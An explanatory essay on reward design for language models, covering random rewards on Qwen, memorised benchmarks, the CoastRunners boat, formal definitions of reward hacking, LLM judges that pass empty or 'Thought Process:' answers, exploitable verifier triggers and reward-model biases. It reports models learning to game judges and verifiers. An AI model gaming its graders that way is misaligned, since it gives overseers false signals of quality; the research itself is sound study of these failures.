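In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a fairly small mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with five different rewards. Before training, the model correctly answered 49.4% of the questions in MATH-500, a standard test.

| Which answers got a mark of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
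| Answers matching the model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| Answers matching a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in a box, as the instructions asked | 13.8 |

Random rewards also raised scores when the chance of a 1 was 70%, 30% or even 0.1%, though the speed of improvement varied. When the chance was zero, nothing changed, because every answer received the same reward.

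The result depended heavily on the model and the test. Random rewards left the scores of most Llama and OLMo2 models, which come from other developers, about the same or lower. Models already trained with reinforcement learning barely improved with almost any reward, including the correct one. Qwen's gains from incorrect and random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after all the models were released.

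The researchers wanted a model that was better at mathematics, but the random reward favoured no particular behaviour. Anyone reading the reward function would have predicted no improvement. Llama improved little, if at all, but Qwen improved substantially with the same reward, so the explanation has to involve the model, the training algorithm or the test.

### A habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues noticed that, before training, 65% of Qwen's answers contained Python code. The model could not run the code, so it predicted the output, often accurately. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. After training with random rewards, up to 95.6% of its answers contained code.

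If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift would have produced roughly half of the gain, raising the score to about 59%. Shao and colleagues don't claim that code explains all of the improvement. They found that Qwen also improved when they rewarded it only for avoiding repetition.

The researchers could produce much of the improvement without any training. When they made Qwen begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening cut one Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. The Llama models they studied did not normally write code, and one OLMo2 model wrote code in 98% of its answers but did better without it. A process that strengthens whatever a model already does would therefore help Qwen and not the others.

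Shao and colleagues think this process is clipping, a part of GRPO that keeps training stable by limiting how far one batch of answers can change a token's probability. In their experiments, the limit was 20% in each direction. Answers with positive advantages stop raising a token's probability once it has risen by more than that, and answers with negative advantages stop lowering it once it has fallen by more than that.

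The limits affect common and rare tokens differently. If a token has a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, while the lower limit is 0.68. Clipping can therefore cancel some of the updates that lower the token's probability but none that raise it, so on average the token becomes more likely. A token with a probability of 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, and can easily hit either one. Random rewards could therefore strengthen the model's existing habits, including writing code.

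When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, although a few runs did very well by chance. But in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result with the same model and most of the same settings. In their runs, scores often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping's upper limit took effect for at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary updates were at least 17 times as large as the effect of clipping.

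That calculation doesn't settle the matter, because the ordinary updates cancel out on average, while a small bias in one direction can build up. The conflicting experiments are harder to dismiss. Shao and colleagues still gave clipping as their explanation when they revised the paper in February 2026, so the disagreement remains.

### Remembered test questions

Another possibility is that Qwen had already been trained on the test questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the questions word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. For Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer test, Qwen completed none of the questions. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 was in Qwen's earlier training data, so random rewards may have helped it recall answers.

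Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it couldn't have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, while random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems that faded on ten-step ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that the gains on MATH-500 came mainly from memorised questions.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the network. As they trained Qwen with rewards for wrong answers, the probability it gave to correct answers to MATH-500 questions rose, but the probability it gave to the full text of questions and answers fell. In Llama, both probabilities fell. They traced the recall to layers 18 to 20 by copying activity from a trained Qwen into the original model, and could strengthen or weaken the effect by adjusting particular neurons.

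However, Yan and colleagues treated a question as memorised if Qwen got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This would include any question Qwen now solved by writing code. They also found a small gain on the newer test, which came from the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They suggest that this gain came from better formatting and abilities the model already had, so even on their account memory isn't the only cause.

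Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, provide the best evidence that random rewards can raise scores on questions a model has not memorised. They used OLMo-2-7B, whose developers had published copies saved at many points during training, and tested it on newly generated school arithmetic problems. One copy scored 13.5% before training with random rewards. After that training, its score rose by an average of 26.8 points over eight runs, and four of them ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

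### The strength of the starting model

Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because random marks do less damage when most answers are already right. They measure the damage by how much advantage the right answers lose compared with correct marking. If n out of G answers are right, the average loss is

n(G − n)/G

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. As expected, a strong version of Llama, trained to imitate a better reasoning model, also improved with random rewards. Its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, though this run had no clipping and later broke down. A smaller Qwen mathematics model did not make similar gains, although Shao and colleagues had seen the same model improve slowly.

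The formula explains why a strong model's scores fluctuate less, but not why they rise. The loss is also 1.75 when only 2 of the 16 answers are right. In every case, the loss equals the advantage that correct marking would have given the right answers, so their average advantage under random rewards is zero. Chen and colleagues add that in stronger models a smaller part of the loss comes from rewarding wrong answers, but this doesn't change the total.

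Mao and colleagues tested the idea by giving two versions of OLMo-2 the same answers with the same random marks. The earlier version came from the end of general training, and the later one from just after the start of a second stage that used more carefully chosen data. If only the quality of the answers mattered, both versions should have improved equally.

| Source of the answers | Average gain of the earlier copy (points) | Average gain of the later copy (points) |
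|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later copy | 2.9 | 13.7 |

Better answers helped, but the later copy gained more than the earlier one from either set of answers. In its best run, its score rose from 13.5% to 80.0% after training on answers from the earlier copy, which scored only 2.5%. So something about the later copy made it easier to improve.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instructions to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. In the best of 32 runs, the model's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instructions, no run scored above 23%. The model had no problems to practise on, so it was probably learning to use skills it already had. Mao and colleagues accept that it may have learned something as superficial as producing answers more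 reliably.

There is similar evidence for Qwen. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues, reported lower starting scores than Qwen's developers or standard evaluations had found, so some of the apparent gain may come from handling the test format better. Shao and colleagues' own results support this. When they added a paragraph of "lorem ipsum", meaningless Latin filler text, to each question, the untrained model scored 68.8%. Training with random rewards had brought it to 70.8%.

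Most of these findings fit the view that random rewards bring out abilities a model already has. Researchers still disagree about whether clipping brings out these abilities and how much of Qwen's gain comes from memory. They also can't predict which models will benefit. Across twelve copies of OLMo-2 from the second stage of training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10.

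Luck probably accounts for some of the larger gains. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain 86.5, so a few lucky runs can outweigh many unlucky ones in the average. Picking out the best run also requires the answer key, which brings back the information that the random rewards left out.

### Better scores without a goal

A search like Eureka's, which ranks rewards by results, would have ranked the random reward for Qwen above the reward for putting answers in a box, even though the box reward encourages the model to follow instructions and the random reward encourages nothing. A high score after training is therefore weak evidence that the reward made sense, unless the same model scores lower when trained with random rewards. Shao and colleagues retested two published training methods that had worked well on Qwen and found that they often failed on other models.

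The content of a reward can still matter a lot. For the copy of OLMo-2 from the end of general training, correct rewards raised the score by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards raised it by an average of 4.3.

Qwen's improvement also isn't an example of a system with a senseless goal. If a fair coin decides each reward, every answer earns 0.5 on average, so no policy is better than any other and the model has nothing to pursue. Mao and colleagues prove that replacing the answer key with any other, even one that is entirely wrong, would not change the probability of any training outcome. Whatever goal best explains the trained model's answers can't have come from the coin. A verifier that makes the same mistake every time is more dangerous, because a model can learn to trigger the mistake.

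## A racing boat that circles and a judge that passes empty answers

A system can exploit a reward that contains no mistake. In the video game CoastRunners, boats race round a course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), most people understand the goal to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would reflect a good race, so it used the score as the reward for an agent.

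The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared a while after being knocked over. It drove in a large circle, timing its movement to hit each target just as it reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a race takes 100 seconds and finishing earns a bonus of 500 points. A circuit of the lagoon takes 10 seconds and hits three targets worth 20 points each. In 100 seconds, a circling boat completes 10 circuits and earns 10 × 3 × 20 = 600 points. Raising the bonus to 700 would make finishing better only if the game stopped soon afterwards, because after 120 seconds the circling boat would have 720. Discounting reduces the bonus more than the circuit points, because the whole bonus comes at the end. If points lose a tenth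 of their value with every 10 seconds of delay, the 700-point bonus is worth only 244 at the start of the race, while the 10 circuits are worth 352.

DeepMind treats the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed which policy was best. Like the bicycle that rode in circles, the boat gained points on every lap and never lost any.

Someone who knew only that targets earned points would probably have made the same assumption as OpenAI. To predict the circling, they would also have needed to know that the targets reappeared and that three of them were close together. With those facts and the point values, they could have calculated in about a minute that circling would score more.

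### When a higher score can mean a worse result

A proxy is a reward that designers use in place of the true reward, which measures what they actually want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

where J is a policy's expected return. Switching from π to π′ raises the proxy but lowers the true reward, as when the boat stops racing and starts to circle.

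They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the true reward is one point per room. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot either definitely cleans a room or definitely doesn't, because it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one, even though it ignores the kitchen.

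This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the kitchen, while another tosses a coin and cleans the attic if it lands heads. The kitchen policy scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The coin-tossing policy averages 0.5 on both, so it scores higher on the proxy even though it is worse on the true reward.

A similar trick works on almost any proxy. If two policies have the same proxy score but one scores higher under the true reward, a small change to the worse policy can raise its proxy score without making it as good as the other. Such changes are always available because a neural network usually assigns a probability to each action, and training can shift those probabilities by tiny amounts. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can vary in this way, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or if one of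 the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The same holds even among policies that are close to the best under the proxy.

If an agent has only a finite list of policies to choose from, there is an unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this result needs an extra condition, which excludes only unusual cases.

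The definition is very strict. A reward for washing dishes is hackable if some policy would leave the dishes dirty but solve climate change, although no robot is likely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues therefore stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. They cite a study in which researchers wrote imperfect rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

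*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a proxy counts as hackable if it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, but the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

### The judge that passed "Thought Process:"

A language model that marks answers is also a proxy, and its loopholes are harder to see than those in a game's scoring rules. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and only had to determine whether the response matched the correct answer.

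During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When the researchers tested the trained model on 5,000 other questions, 94.26% of its outputs were only the words "Thought Process:", and another 3% were "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge passed about 90% of these outputs.

Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten responses with no content, including a single space, a colon and the word "Solution". On average, Llama 3 70B passed them 80.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. Some individual results were much worse than these averages. On one set of mathematics questions, Claude 4 Sonnet passed a single space 57.7% of the time.

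The instructions for these general-purpose judges told them to answer NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete, so anyone reading them would have expected an empty response to fail. Submitting an empty response would have revealed the problem, but someone had to think of trying it.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, but *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that models with no special training to judge were still easy to exploit as judges on school mathematics.

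Luck can determine whether a model finds a loophole. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) trained a very small Qwen model ten times on 500 mathematics problems, using a different random seed each time and a 30-billion-parameter model as the judge. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly passed at least 200 of the run's 8,000 answers. Five of the ten runs collapsed, as did three of ten on an easier set of problems. Across both sets, 88% of the wrongly passed answers were empty. Some of the others imitated the hidden text that chatbot software puts around messages, such as "You are a helpful assistant".

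When the model being trained was larger, with 7 billion parameters, the same judge wrongly passed between 96 and 191 answers in each of three runs. The larger model solved more problems and exploited the judge less, but it still exploited it. A different judge, built specifically to check answers, led to a collapse in all five runs. When a solution broke off before reaching a final answer, this judge invented one and passed the solution.

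### Why training finds some errors and not others

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors to a verifier to find out which ones a model will exploit. Their models had to do sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can mark perfectly. The table shows how Qwen3-1.7B did on new sums after training with each version of the verifier.

| Verifier used in training | Accuracy on new sums |
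|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6% |
| No errors | 85.6% |
| Passes a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% |
| Fails a random half of right answers | 84.1% |
| Fails right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

Random errors do little harm here because the model can't make them more likely. They only slow learning, as Gupta and Joshi's rule for random errors predicts.

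A model can also learn to avoid verifier errors that mark right answers wrong. In an extreme test, the verifier marked every answer in English wrong. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo3-7B got past the language-detection software by adding repetitive English words. Both then got better at the sums.

Errors that pass wrong answers are more dangerous if the model can trigger them. When the trigger was the word "Certainly", the model started its answer with that word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Once nearly every answer passed, the training algorithm, GRPO, had almost no differences between marks to learn from, so the model stopped improving.

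With "python", the model wrote Python code that it couldn't run and made up the output. The same habit had helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the experiments with random rewards. Here, though, the made-up outputs were wrong and still passed, so training strengthened the habit at the expense of the step-by-step working that produced right answers. The model ended up far worse than before training.

Egashira and colleagues then trained OLMo3-7B 51 times, each time with a verifier that passed any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. The outcome depended mainly on how often the untrained model already used the phrase and on whether answers with the phrase tended to be right. They measured the second factor with the conditional advantage:

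C(t) = average of A*(y) over all answers y that contain t

Here t is the phrase, and A*(y) is the advantage that answer y would get from a perfect verifier. C(t) is positive if answers with the phrase are right more often than other answers to the same questions. These are four of the phrases:

| Phrase that earned a pass | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
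|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The two phrases with a positive conditional advantage are part of a normal worked solution. The model used them more and still got many of the sums right, but it stopped improving too early. "Reason step by" comes from the model's instructions, which the model learned to copy out repeatedly without giving an answer.

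Any answer containing "Let me verify" would also have passed. The phrase was rarer, though, and answers containing it were wrong more often than average, so the model used it less as it learned to do the sums. A perfect maximiser of this reward would have included the phrase in every answer, but the trained model learned arithmetic instead because training reached that solution first. In another test, the "python" error did not harm a version of Qwen that never wrote "python" to begin with, since that version never received the false reward.

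The effect also depends on how often the exploit works. When "python" got a false pass only half the time, the models did not exploit it and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier. When it worked 80% of the time, learning was much slower, and Qwen's accuracy fell before it recovered.

A rough comparison suggests why. An answer with made-up code is nearly always wrong, so its average reward is about 0.5 if the error occurs half the time. The average reward for ordinary working is only about 0.2 at first, but it overtakes the reward for code once the model gets more than half of its sums right. If the error occurs 80% of the time, ordinary working needs about 80% accuracy to overtake, which is close to the best that Qwen achieved with a perfect verifier. Gupta and Joshi's explanation, a low conditional advantage, can't account for the difference, because conditional advantage depends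 on whether answers are truly right, not on how often the error occurs.

The number of wrong answers that a verifier passes before training therefore doesn't reliably predict how much harm it will do. Egashira and colleagues also compared a verifier that passed answers slightly too high or too low with one that passed errors in only one of those directions. The one-sided verifier made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, perhaps because it taught the model to overestimate or underestimate.

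The errors in these experiments were artificial, and real ones may be harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied a widely used set of programming tests that let some wrong programs pass. Gupta and Joshi report that these errors raised the reward during training by about 8 percentage points but hardly changed the models' accuracy on other tests. Over 800 steps of training, wrong programs did not become more likely to pass, so the models apparently did not learn to exploit the errors.

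Someone who read a rule that passed any answer containing "python" would expect trouble. But they would need to look at the model's answers before training to tell that the same rule with "Certainly" would do less harm, and with "let me verify" almost none. A similar check worked in the study of programming tests, where 16 sample programs per task were enough to predict where the tests would reward wrong code.

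### What has worked against these exploits

OpenAI suggested three remedies for the boat: learning from human players, adding human feedback, and training on many games so that the agent could infer that the goal of a race is to finish. It had not tested any of them on the game, and it warned that an agent could draw the wrong lesson from other games.

There is better evidence for retraining the judge. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions, kept only the opening sentence of each and labelled it NO. They trained a new 7-billion-parameter judge on these and 160,000 ordinary examples. It passed the ten empty responses 0.1% of the time on average and agreed with human markers as often as GPT-4o did. However, they tested it only on fixed responses and did not use it to train another model.

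Li and colleagues taught their 30-billion-parameter judge to reject short strings that had fooled it, then repeated the 20 training runs on the two sets of problems with the retrained judge. None of them collapsed, and the number of empty answers that the judge passed fell from 11,594 to 74. On the harder set, the share of right answers rose from 15.4% to 19.0%. This is direct evidence that retraining the judge works, but only for one small model, one judge and mathematics problems.

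Changing what the judge sees can also help. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question and left only the response and the correct answer, Qwen2.5-72B's rate of false passes fell from 87.6% to zero on school mathematics, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a broader set of reasoning questions. The researchers suspect that large judges tend to solve the question themselves and compare the correct answer with their own solution, ignoring the response. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote of five verdicts was unreliable, and raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate on harder mathematics from 22.1% to 51.6%. These tests also used fixed responses.

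Egashira and colleagues tried switching to a perfect verifier at regular intervals. Using it every tenth step was mostly enough to correct errors that had stopped improvement early. With "python", the model still collapsed unless they used it every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses a related method for models that predict how a computer environment will respond. Such a model can raise its score by praising its own prediction, so part of the reward comes from a fixed rule that the judge can't influence.

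Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against this kind of exploit during training, each on one task or a few models. They found no remedy shown to work against every kind of verifier error.

Blocking one exploit can also lead to another. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models learned to earn reward from a small judge with very long replies, needless questions and word-for-word repetition of earlier lines. The researchers filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward based on length, but the models found new tricks. The tricks worked less well on a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5. However, the researchers didn't train any model against that judge because it would have cost too much, so their results don't show whether a model could have learned to exploit it too.

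## What reward models for chatbots score highest and lowest

Most of what people ask a chatbot, such as how to comfort a friend, has no answer key for a verifier to use, so developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will choose, and the chatbot trains on the reward model's scores. Nobody can read a reward model the way they can read the code of Eureka's rewards, but if the answers are short enough, researchers can score every possible one and look at the ranking.

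### Turning choices into scores

To make a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and replace the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives the usual formula for training it, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

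P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of two answers to the same question. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a 3-point lead for A gives 0.95. For a question about the greatest thing ever, one open reward model scores "LOVE" at 4.562 and "sonder" at 4.219. The difference is 0.343, so the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.71), or about 0.58, which is in effect a prediction that 58% of people would choose "LOVE" over "sonder".

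Training compares these predictions with what people chose, then raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the score of the other. The adjustment is proportional to the probability that the formula gave to the answer the person didn't choose, so unexpected choices change the scores more. Here it would be proportional to 0.42 if the person picked "LOVE" and to 0.58 if they picked "sonder".

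Only the differences between a reward model's scores matter. Adding 100 to every score would change neither the model's predictions nor a chatbot trained on the scores with GRPO, so a score of zero has no special meaning, and a 4 from one reward model can't be compared with a 4 from another.

### Every one-word answer to one question

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examined ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3. Nine ranked in the top twenty on RewardBench, a public test of how well reward models pick the better of two answers, and the tenth was the best 2-billion-parameter model.

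The researchers gave each model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3's has about 128,000, including words and parts of words in many languages, scraps of code, emoji and blank spaces. Because the search covered every token, the top one is the best possible one-token answer by the model's own scoring.

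In the smallest model, which uses Gemma, "LOVE" scored highest and "felicity" second, followed by other spellings of "love". "Sonder" came next, a word that the writer John Koenig invented in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. Most of the other high-scoring tokens were forms of "wonder", "hope", "bliss" and "joy". "Miraculous" scored slightly higher than "miracle", although only "miracle" is a grammatical answer.

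The lowest-scoring tokens were mostly words for killing and sexual violence, along with slurs and swear words, but "pathologist" was also among them, at −9.25. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between "LOVE" and "pathologist" means odds of about a million to one that a person would choose "LOVE" as the greatest thing ever. "Killers" scored only 0.06 points lower than "pathologist", so the model predicts that people would be split almost evenly between those two. Christian and colleagues don't explain why "pathologist" scored so low. Perhaps the word appeared mostly in texts about violent deaths.

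A second model from the same developer, built on Llama 3.2, scored "freedom" highest, ahead of "LOVE" and "LIFE", and also scored "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. Its lowest-scoring tokens were mainly fragments of code, such as ".assertFalse". Christian and colleagues suggest that the violent words at the bottom of the first model's list come from training for harmlessness, and the code at the bottom of the second's from training for helpfulness. But in a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) note that the developer trained both models on the same preference data. The data alone therefore can't explain why the lists differ.

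Both models also gave some of their lowest scores to words for Black or gay people. The researchers think these words probably appear too often in the unsafe or rejected answers in the training data and too rarely in ordinary ones. Hate-speech filters have had a similar fault, flagging harmless sentences for containing words like "Muslim".

All ten rankings were somewhat alike, but some pairs were much more alike than others. Models with similar positions on RewardBench tended to produce similar rankings, as did models built on the same base. When the researchers considered several possible explanations together, these two factors combined accounted for 80% of the variation in how closely the rankings matched.

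### The best, the worst and the most common

Changing "greatest" to "best" made little difference. Changing it to "worst" did not fully reverse the rankings. Many tokens scored poorly on both questions, and a few scored well on both, including "depends", "impossible" and, again, "sonder". A model that rates "sonder" highly as both the best and the worst thing ever seems to be rewarding something other than how well the word answers the question.

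The wording of the question also affected which distinctions the models made. Christian and colleagues compared the models' scores with expert ratings of how positive or negative each word is. They found that in eight of the ten models, scores for the "greatest" question separated good from very good words more sharply than bad from very bad ones. For the "worst" question, the pattern reversed on average, but only five of the ten models showed the reversal.

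People do something similar. When psychologists asked people which of two holidays they would choose, people tended to pick the one with more striking good and bad points, and they tended to pick the same one when asked which they would cancel. Developers normally ask people only which answer is better, not which is worse. The researchers worry that this leaves reward models less able to tell bad answers from terrible ones, but they did not test this by training a model on people's judgments of which answer is worse.

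Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. The effect was statistically significant in all ten models for the "best" question, eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst", partly because positive words are more common in English. After the researchers adjusted for that, the effect was significant in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst". The evidence for a bias towards common words is therefore strong only for the "worst" question.

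### What people rank highly

To compare the reward models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two items from Wikipedia, which can be things, people or ideas, and asks which they rank higher. About 12,500 users had made 1.8 million choices among more than 7,000 items. The researchers then used the reward models to score each item as an answer to the question "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

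A typical reward model puts two random items in the same order as the website's users about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Two reward models put them in the same order about 78% of the time. "Unconditional love" came first in five of the models, "Sports bra" in another, and *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about mathematics, art and music, in yet another. The table shows some of the largest differences.

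| Item | Rank among people | Average rank among the reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Technology | 48 | 634 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

Some of the gap comes from the comparison itself. The website's users are not a representative sample, they see pictures, and they answer "Which do you rank higher?", while the models got a different question. "Electronics" may win many contests on the site without anyone thinking it the greatest thing ever. But these differences can't easily explain why "Black people" fell by more than 6,000 places. That fall also fits the low scores for similar words in the token rankings. Most of the models also placed the Holocaust, which the users ranked last, well above the bottom.

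The developers of these models wanted the scores to stand in for human preferences. Nobody would have predicted the sports bra result from the training data and the formula alone, and the models' good performance on RewardBench did not reveal it.

### Whether one-word answers are a fair test

Paid raters rarely see one-word answers and almost never see scraps of code, so a reward model's score for such an answer is a guess about something very unlike its training data. An inaccurate score may do no harm if the chatbot never gives that answer, since training only scores what the chatbot writes. This applies especially to the bottom of the rankings, because a chatbot that already avoids slurs and stray code won't learn anything from their exact order. Christian and colleagues accept that looking at single tokens limits what anyone can conclude, and they didn't train a chatbot with the rewards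 they examined in either of their studies.

The researchers also looked at longer answers, but could not score them all, because Gemma's vocabulary allows about 17 million billion answers of just three tokens. They used a search method that starts from any string, works out which single-token swaps should raise the score most, and tries those. With the small Gemma-based model and the question "What is the best thing ever?", the search turned a row of x's into a string that scored 9.68 and ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" For the worst thing ever, one of the highest-scoring strings it found ended "This famous response WINS!" The lowest-scoring strings for both questions were mostly code.

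These results match the single-token rankings in several ways. Warm words still scored well when the question was about the best thing. A word for Jewish people appeared in some of the lowest-scoring short strings for both the "greatest" and the "worst" questions, which suggests that the model penalises any mention of the group. But the high-scoring strings are often ungrammatical, and no person would choose them over a plain sentence. Since the search tries only some of the possible swaps, even higher-scoring strings may exist.

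The main reply to the objection is that training a chatbot is also a search for high scores. A chatbot may start out giving only ordinary answers, but each round of training moves it towards whatever scores better, which can take it away from the answers that people compared. Lambert lists repeated rare tokens as a sign of over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that random tokens scored very low on a top-ranked reward model, so being unfamiliar isn't enough to get a high score, but a search found nonsense that scored well above answers by GPT-5.

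Faults also show up in ordinary answers. OpenAI warns that reward models can learn accidental patterns in the labelled data, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a preference for superficial features of style. It investigates what its own reward models have learned by searching for a written list of criteria that agrees with their choices as often as possible. Such a list can cover answers of any length, but it only approximates the reward model, whereas the token rankings are exact.

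### The penalty for moving away from the starting point

Developers usually limit how far a chatbot can go in pursuit of high scores. During training, they maximise

average score − λ × KL(π, π₀)

where π is the chatbot's current policy, π₀ is the policy it started with, and λ (the Greek letter lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the two policies are. To calculate it, take an answer y from the current chatbot, find the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y), which shows how much more likely the answer has become, and average over many answers. Christian and colleagues describe a penalty of this kind as typical when developers train a language model against a reward model. Unlike the clipping in GRPO, it limits the total change over many batches of answers.

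The best policy under this rule has a simple form:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

Here r(y) is the score of answer y, and Z is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its score.

Suppose a chatbot initially answers "love" 1,000 times as often as "felicity". The small Gemma-based model scores "felicity" at 4.469 and lower-case "love" at 4.344, a difference of 0.125. With no penalty, the chatbot should always say "felicity". If the penalty weight λ is 1, the odds of "felicity" rise by a factor of exp(0.125), or 1.13, and the chatbot still says "love" about 880 times as often. If λ is 0.01, the factor is exp(12.5), or about 268,000, and the chatbot says "felicity" about 268 times as often as "love".

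A moderate penalty works well against gibberish, because the starting chatbot has almost no chance of writing it and even a very high score can't make up for that. It does less to prevent a small bias among answers the chatbot already gives fairly often. One such bias, towards mentioning goblins, reached users of ChatGPT. The penalty may even add to the bias towards common words, since it favours whatever the starting chatbot already says. Christian and colleagues suggest that the reward models' higher scores for common words may be one reason chatbots write so generically, but leave open how the two effects interact.

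### Values that come from the base model

The 2026 study investigated why one model put "love" first and the other "freedom". It used psychologists' lists of words about agency, meaning a person's own goals and abilities ("freedom", "success"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "family"). It tested the same ten reward models on 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

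On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative questions, both differences reversed. The effects were of medium size. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. For the Gemma-based models, the averages were 5 and 0.

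Christian and colleagues then looked at the language models from which developers had built the reward models. They measured how likely Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B were to answer with each word. They found the same difference in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the original versions, which had only learned to predict text, so the difference existed before developers trained the reward models.

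For a second test, they used the formula for the best policy in reverse. If we know a chatbot's probabilities before and after training, we can work out the reward that would have produced the change:

r(y) = λ × log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant

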